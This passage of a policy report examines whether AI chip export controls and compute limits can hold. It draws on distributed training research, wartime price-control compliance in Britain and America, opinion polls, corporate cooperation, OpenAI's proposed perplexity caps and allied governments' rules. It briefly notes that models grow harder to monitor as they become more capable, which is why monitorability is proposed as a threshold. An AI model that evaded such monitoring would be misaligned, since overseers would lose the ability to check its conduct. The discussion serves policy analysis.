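Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers found that one such method, DiLoCo, matched ordinary training on small models while sending 500 times less data between eight groups of chips. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents, whereas a leading model is trained on tens of thousands of chips. Google has trained much larger models than Prime Intellect's across several data centres,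 but it owns those sites and the fast links between them.

These results make it likely that scattered training works, but not that a barred developer could do it cheaply at the frontier. If one could, the November 2026 rule would lose much of its force, because a Chinese company could train one model on many rented clusters that each stay below the threshold. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted cluster size, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that such training produces. Each of these measures would require monitoring more people, and a skilled developer could probably disguise the traffic.

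ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use their rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. Those delays would matter for a run split between China and Malaysia, but hardly at all for a run inside a single Malaysian data centre.

### Which losses are reversible

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether major governments could still restrain AI development worldwide if they later agreed it was too dangerous. The proposed system would ban training runs above a compute limit and move large clusters into monitored data centres. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose this option and judges how hard each would be to undo.

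| Barnett's judgement | Developments |
| --- | --- |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods that need far less training compute, or get more from a model by running it for longer; the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of models that can operate without people |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips or of new production; distributed training; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
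| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

These are judgements rather than measurements, but the general order seems right. Governments can hire inspectors or reopen negotiations, but nobody can take back a method once it is published. The developments also make one another worse, since untracked chips weaken controls more when training needs fewer of them and when they no longer have to be in one place.

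Acting early, as Barnett recommends, has drawbacks. One arises from the advice to use export controls on manufacturing equipment to keep chip production concentrated. These controls slow new producers, but they also give a large country such as China a stronger reason to develop its own equipment. If China succeeds, officials will have to track a second supply chain, which they cannot inspect without Beijing's consent.

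## Acceptance by the public, firms and allied governments

Citizens, firms and foreign governments can each make a control fail by refusing to cooperate. Citizens bear its costs and elect the officials who keep it in force, while firms have to carry it out. Foreign governments have to enforce or at least tolerate it wherever companies make and ship the goods. Wartime price controls depended mainly on citizens, because any shopper or shopkeeper could break them.

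### Evasion in wartime Britain and America

Britain and the United States both controlled prices and rationed goods during the Second World War, so comparing them is probably the best historical test of why people obey such rules. Mills and Rockoff (1987), in *Compliance with Price Controls in the United States and the United Kingdom*, found less evasion in Britain than in the United States.

One popular explanation is national character. A companion recalled on Econlib that the economist George Stigler, who toured Europe after the war, joked that the British obeyed all laws, the French none and the Americans only the good ones.

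Britain may also have had less inflation to hold back. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz found in one comparison that money per unit of output grew by 11.1 per cent in the United States and 7.6 per cent in Britain. Mills and Rockoff reply that the British figure is lower mainly because its starting point already includes the war years. From 1937–38 to 1944–46, the two countries' growth rates were almost identical.

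They conclude that the key was how tightly the British government regimented the economy. It controlled every stage of production, limited the range of products at each stage, and spent relatively more on managing and enforcing the rules.

Clothes rationing shows why it helps to control every stage of supply. A British shop had to collect coupons from customers and hand them to the wholesaler to get new stock, and the wholesaler had to pass them on to the manufacturer. A shop that sold coats without collecting coupons soon ran out because it could not replace them.

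Limiting the range of products made cheating easier to spot. The British government set specifications for "utility" clothing and furniture, which left manufacturers less room to cut quality or push customers towards more expensive lines. American manufacturers did both. According to Econlib, they sold fattier hamburger and smaller candy bars, and the US government repeatedly failed to make clothing companies keep their cheaper lines. Britain also closed some factories in consumer industries and concentrated output in the rest, mainly to free workers and space for the war. Galbraith's agency, the Office of Price Administration (OPA), left the structure of American industry alone.

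Mills and Rockoff tested the effect of enforcement with an equation that predicts each country's price level from money, income and interest rates between 1915 and 1960. When they added the number of enforcement cases relative to national output, more cases were associated with lower prices in both countries. They claim only that this is consistent with their argument. They are right to be cautious, because officials brought such cases only in years with price controls, so the result cannot separate the effect of enforcement from that of rationing and the other controls in force at the time.

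Evasion is hard to measure. Mills and Rockoff tried five indirect indicators of true wartime prices, including raw material use and the amount of currency people held, and found none satisfactory.

### How much Americans cheated

Between February 1941 and May 1947, OPA and its predecessor imposed 259,966 sanctions, according to the Independent Institute. Officials charged about one business in fifteen with illegal transactions and gave one in five some kind of warning. OPA had between 2,000 and 5,000 investigators at different times, helped by thousands of part-time volunteers. The total works out at roughly 8 to 21 sanctions a year per investigator.

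Cato Institute's *Let's Not Romanticize World War II Price Controls* (2022) reports that the Office of Price Administration estimated that black markets accounted for 3 to 4 per cent of the cost of all food. Hidden price increases of all kinds were larger. Simon Kuznets's figures show prices rising 15.6 per cent under the controls, while Friedman and Schwartz estimated 27 per cent, which would put true prices about 10 per cent above the recorded ones by the end. Some of that gap reflects lower-quality goods rather than secret payments.

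In *Price and Wage Controls in Four Wartime Periods*, Rockoff (1981) compared American controls during the two world wars, the Korean War and the Vietnam War (the controls of 1971 to 1974). He examined the size of the bureaucracies that ran the controls and the controls' effect on prices, but drew only tentative conclusions. He also discussed Galbraith's "margin of tolerance", the amount of excess demand that controls can withstand before they stop working. In a 1984 book, he concluded that a modern state can hold prices down even when demand far exceeds output, but only through "a drastic regimentation of economic life".

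American controls already cover most stages of China's chip supply, from lithography machines to rented computing power. They have done less to limit the range of products, so Nvidia was able to design the H20 to fall below the 2023 performance limits, much as a clothing company could change its product line to escape a price ceiling.

### Fairness and enforcement

Roodhouse (2013) argues in *Black Market Britain* that many Britons who could have cheated did not, even though shortages were real, the regulations had loopholes and enforcement was haphazard. He attributes their restraint more to acceptance of the idea of a fair share than to patriotism or respect for the law.

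The best evidence of public acceptance in Roodhouse's *Rationing returns* is that a large surplus of wartime clothing coupons stayed in circulation unsold, despite the profits in trading them. One dealer recalled buying coupons for sixpence or a shilling and selling them for three shillings or more, at least three times what he had paid. Lord Woolton, the minister of food, thought that rationing depended on its justice and, perhaps more importantly, on the public's belief in its purpose and fair administration. People also expected to receive their full ration whenever they wanted it, and to see cheats punished.

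In a review of Roodhouse's *Black Market Britain*, Naylor (2015) suspects that Roodhouse is right to call the black market "socially significant but economically unimportant". But he objects that Roodhouse never clearly separates black-market deals from "grey" ones, such as favours for regular customers, so another reader could reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

Fairness and enforcement probably worked together in Britain. Fairness alone does not easily explain why Britain did better than the United States, where the government also appealed to it, and enforcement alone does not explain the unsold coupons. Requiring shops to pass coupons to wholesalers made cheating harder and reassured customers that their neighbours were getting no more than they were. An export ban can include similar tracking, but it does not offer barred buyers a fair share.

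Fairness matters to the firms that an export ban restricts. At first, economists at the US Office of Price Administration often adjusted individual prices to relieve particular shortages, and each adjustment brought more lobbying and complaints. In April 1943 President Roosevelt froze most prices, which was less efficient but easier to defend. Case-by-case licences for AI chips invite lobbying in the same way as the early price adjustments. The January 2026 policy on the H200 followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

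### What Americans think about AI and chip sales

In an AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026), 64 per cent of American adults said AI is developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. About 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

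Opinion is less settled when a poll mentions a trade-off. In a September Politico poll described in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

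Several polls come closer to the actual controls:

- American Compass' AI and China Survey (2026) asked about chip sales to China, after giving arguments on each side.
- AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Toplines* (2026) asked about three bills and about general priorities.
- NPR's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026) covers trade with China more broadly.
- Verasight's *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* (2025) asked one question about restricting China's access to technology.
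- TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports a 2024 question about exporting AI models.

| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American Compass, May 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Ban all AI chip sales to China, sell only less advanced chips, or sell the most advanced | 58%, 33%, 9% |
| NPR, May 2026 | US public | Prohibit US companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China | About 70% in favour |
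| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,023 likely voters | For advanced chips, restrict sales when national security requires it, or help American companies sell more | 64%, 25%, 11% unsure |
| Verasight, April 2025 | 1,000 adults | Approve or disapprove of policies that restrict China's access to critical technologies, such as AI | 40%, 17%, 44% neutral |
| TIME, June 2024 | 1,040 Americans | Make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries | 63% agree, 14% disagree |

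Survey answers depend a lot on the choices offered. Verasight let people answer "neutral", and 44 per cent did. American Compass gave no "not sure" option on chips, so every respondent appears to have a view. American Compass campaigns for a complete ban, although its questions set out both sides fairly.

The AI Policy Institute, which favours a more cautious approach to AI, found 66 per cent support for the AI Overwatch Act. The institute told respondents that the bill would strengthen congressional oversight of exports, but not that it might block sales. Support for the Chip Security Act was 60 per cent, with 24 per cent unsure, and that question also left out any drawbacks.

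The groups most worried about AI are not always the most supportive of a chip ban, so politicians cannot treat general worry about AI as support for export controls. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, but in the American Compass poll, 67 per cent of Republicans wanted to ban all chip sales to China, compared with 50 per cent of Democrats. Age groups show the same reversal. People under 30 were more concerned about AI than people over 60, but only 39 per cent of those born after 1996 wanted a complete ban. That last figure comes from 122 people, so it could easily be off by several points.

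Support for a chip ban also coexists with a wish for more trade with China. In the American Compass poll, 66 per cent wanted President Trump to seek a deal to increase economic cooperation with China, and only 12 per cent wanted a harder line. NPR found that 62 per cent opposed a significant cut in trade with China, especially because it could raise prices. These results suggest that people support a chip ban partly because they expect it to cost them nothing.

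### When public acceptance matters

An export ban on chips can work without much public attention because only a few designers, foundries and server makers have to obey it, and Chinese buyers would not consent to it whatever Americans thought. Recent policy supports this. In the six months to May 2026, the US government approved sales of almost 880,000 AI chips to China, although most respondents in the American Compass poll wanted no sales. Common Dreams' *New Poll* (2026) reported in late November that voters wanted to pause Nvidia's sales to China, but Nvidia had said six days earlier that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips.

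Public opinion probably has more effect on how long a ban lasts than on whether companies obey it. Congress can tighten or end the rules, and voters may care much more once the rules hurt them. China's rare-earth restrictions closed a Ford plant for a week in 2025. No poll has yet tested whether Americans would still support a chip ban if China answered it by cutting off parts for cars or household goods.

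Restrictions on models affect the domestic public more directly than chip controls do. When the government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreigners off two models, American customers lost access as well. A lasting rule would probably require identity checks on ordinary users, some of whom would resent them or borrow someone else's account. If 100 million people used a restricted service and 1 per cent helped someone evade the rule, that would be a million people, far more than any chip regulator has to deal with.

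People who support such a rule might not help enforce it. Unlike a wartime shopper who reported an overcharging grocer, a person who reports a resold AI account gains nothing and may damage a friendship. The TIME poll, the only one here about model access, asked about exports to adversaries, so respondents could approve without giving up any access themselves.

The claim that public acceptance matters less for chips is therefore fairly well supported for day-to-day compliance, but less so for a ban that has to last many years.

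### Chip sellers and model developers

Companies can obey a control without helping it succeed. A company that only obeys stops the sales the rule prohibits, while one that cooperates also looks for suspicious buyers, shares what it finds, and avoids designing products that fall just below the limit. Governments can compel obedience much more easily than this kind of cooperation.

During the Second World War, many large American companies did more than comply with government controls. According to Econlib, Galbraith believed that these firms employed many administrators willing to shift their allegiance to the government, at least until the war ended. Rockoff found that the largest corporations had a good record of compliance. The companies also had large government orders and expected the controls to end.

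Nvidia has neither of those reasons to accept losing China. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In November, after Huang temporarily stepped down, Nvidia created a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls. The company's existing compliance teams now report to the committee and to the chief executive, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

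The committee may lead to more careful checks, but Nvidia's decision to stop shipping licensed chips is weak evidence that the company's attitude has changed. The Chinese government was already blocking most of those deliveries, so Nvidia gave up little by stopping.

Anthropic supports chip controls and refuses to sell its own models to Chinese companies. Unlike Nvidia, it stands to gain from the controls, because they limit its Chinese competitors' computing power and leave more chips for American buyers, including Anthropic. Its support therefore warrants as much skepticism as Nvidia's opposition, though its arguments may still be right. Its refusal to serve Chinese companies is more convincing than its support for chip controls, because the refusal loses it sales.

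Chinese companies affected by the rules have not accepted them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November restriction on remote access "sets everyone back in China". The Indian Express also describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips. The patterns alone cannot show whether the developers smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

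### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a control that would bind AI developers themselves. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on how capable AI models may become, with perplexity as the common measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). The proposal came after a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a report on AI speeding up AI research had alarmed many in the industry (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*).

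Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word or piece of a word, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If it gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n pieces that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives each one 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Because better models have lower perplexity, a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Developers would have to test their models on the same text, and none could have trained on it, since models predict text they were trained on unusually well.

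On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people should rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also wrote that a developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. OpenAI also published its own perplexity figures over time.

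Perplexity alone would be an incomplete measure because a model can become more capable without getting better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, could make a model much better at coding without changing its perplexity. A limit on perplexity could therefore push developers towards reinforcement learning. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which partly addresses this problem, but developers would then have to agree on those evaluations too.

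OpenAI says that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether competitors follow similar standards, and that pausing its most capable models in September had a real competitive cost. Suppose a developer gains B if every developer keeps the limit, and loses L if it keeps the limit while another breaks it. If p is the chance that all the others comply, keeping the limit pays when

pB > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(B + L)

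If the loss is twice the gain, the developer has to be at least 67 per cent confident that all the others will comply. With three competitors, each independently 90 per cent likely to comply, the chance that all three do is about 73 per cent, which is enough. With nine competitors, it falls to 39 per cent. An agreement is therefore much easier to maintain among the four leading American developers than among a larger group that also includes the companies that publish open-weight models.

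If developers publish comparable figures that outsiders can check, each should become more confident in the others. OpenAI's figures are a useful start, but its statement does not commit the company to limiting its next model. A limit also tends to favor whichever company is ahead when it begins, because it slows competitors who might overtake that company.

### Four allied governments

American officials need local help to inspect foreign factories and prosecute smugglers. Four allied or friendly governments matter most.

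| Government | What its companies supply | Main steps on exports to China | What it risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | Licences for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines since September 2023 | ASML's sales and Chinese retaliation |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and chemicals | Licences for 23 types of equipment since July 2023 | Equipment sales and supplies of rare earths |
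| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Its companies follow American rules on memory | Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China |
| Taiwan | Foundry work, packaging and servers | Licences for exports to Huawei and SMIC since June 2025 | Chinese pressure and its defence ties with the United States |

The Dutch and Japanese governments have given the most formal consent. After talks with the US government in January 2023, each wrote its own licensing rules without naming China. Both put their companies' sales in China at risk. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, for example, earned more than 40 per cent of its revenue there in the year to March 2024. When the United States extended its authority over foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted both countries because they had equivalent rules.

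South Korea has had less choice, because Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory plants in China that depend on American equipment. In October 2023, the US government gave the two companies open-ended permission to supply those plants. It announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw this permission, and then replaced it with yearly approvals. The companies' dependence gives them a strong incentive to obey American rules, but after these changes the South Korean government has little reason to trust that the terms will last.

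Taiwan's government added Huawei and SMIC to its own control list and prosecutes illegal exports of AI chips. Taiwan is probably the least likely of the four to defy the US government openly, because it relies on American weapons and support against China.

Some members of Congress would rather compel allies than persuade them, and the MATCH Act would make companies in allied countries follow the same rules on chipmaking equipment as American companies. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 63 per cent of likely voters supported the act and 14 per cent opposed it. Support was 77 per cent among Republicans and 50 per cent among independents. American voters would bear little of the cost, which would fall largely on Dutch and Japanese companies and their workers.

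### The effect of American reversals

Allies also have to consider whether the United States will keep its own rules. It tightened its policy on chip sales to China in April 2025, relaxed it that August, relaxed it further in January 2026, and restricted remote access in November. The Dutch government was still withholding advanced lithography machines to limit how many chips China could make when the US government decided to sell China chips better than China's own.

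A dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips with a Chinese owner, shows how an ally can be left exposed when the US reverses a control. In September 2025 the US government extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which would have covered Nexperia. A day later the Dutch government took control of major decisions at the company, citing management failures. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and some carmakers ran short of parts. In November the US government suspended its rule for a year as part of a truce with China. The Dutch government suspended its order soon afterwards, but the split between Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese operations continued.

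The Dutch and Japanese governments kept their equipment controls throughout 2025 despite American reversals. Those reversals are more likely to weaken cooperation when the US government asks allies for new restrictions. Suppose a new restriction would immediately cost an ally €2 billion in lost orders and Chinese retaliation, and bring it security benefits worth €500 million for each year that the other countries keep their rules. The ally would break even only after four years, so it should refuse if it expects the United States to relax its own rules within two.

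The risk of retaliation is still growing. After the November rule, China's Ministry of Commerce promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA. Putting American limits on chip sales into law would make them harder for a president to reverse, which might reassure Dutch and Japanese officials. The MATCH Act could have the opposite effect if it forces those officials to accept rules they would have preferred to negotiate.
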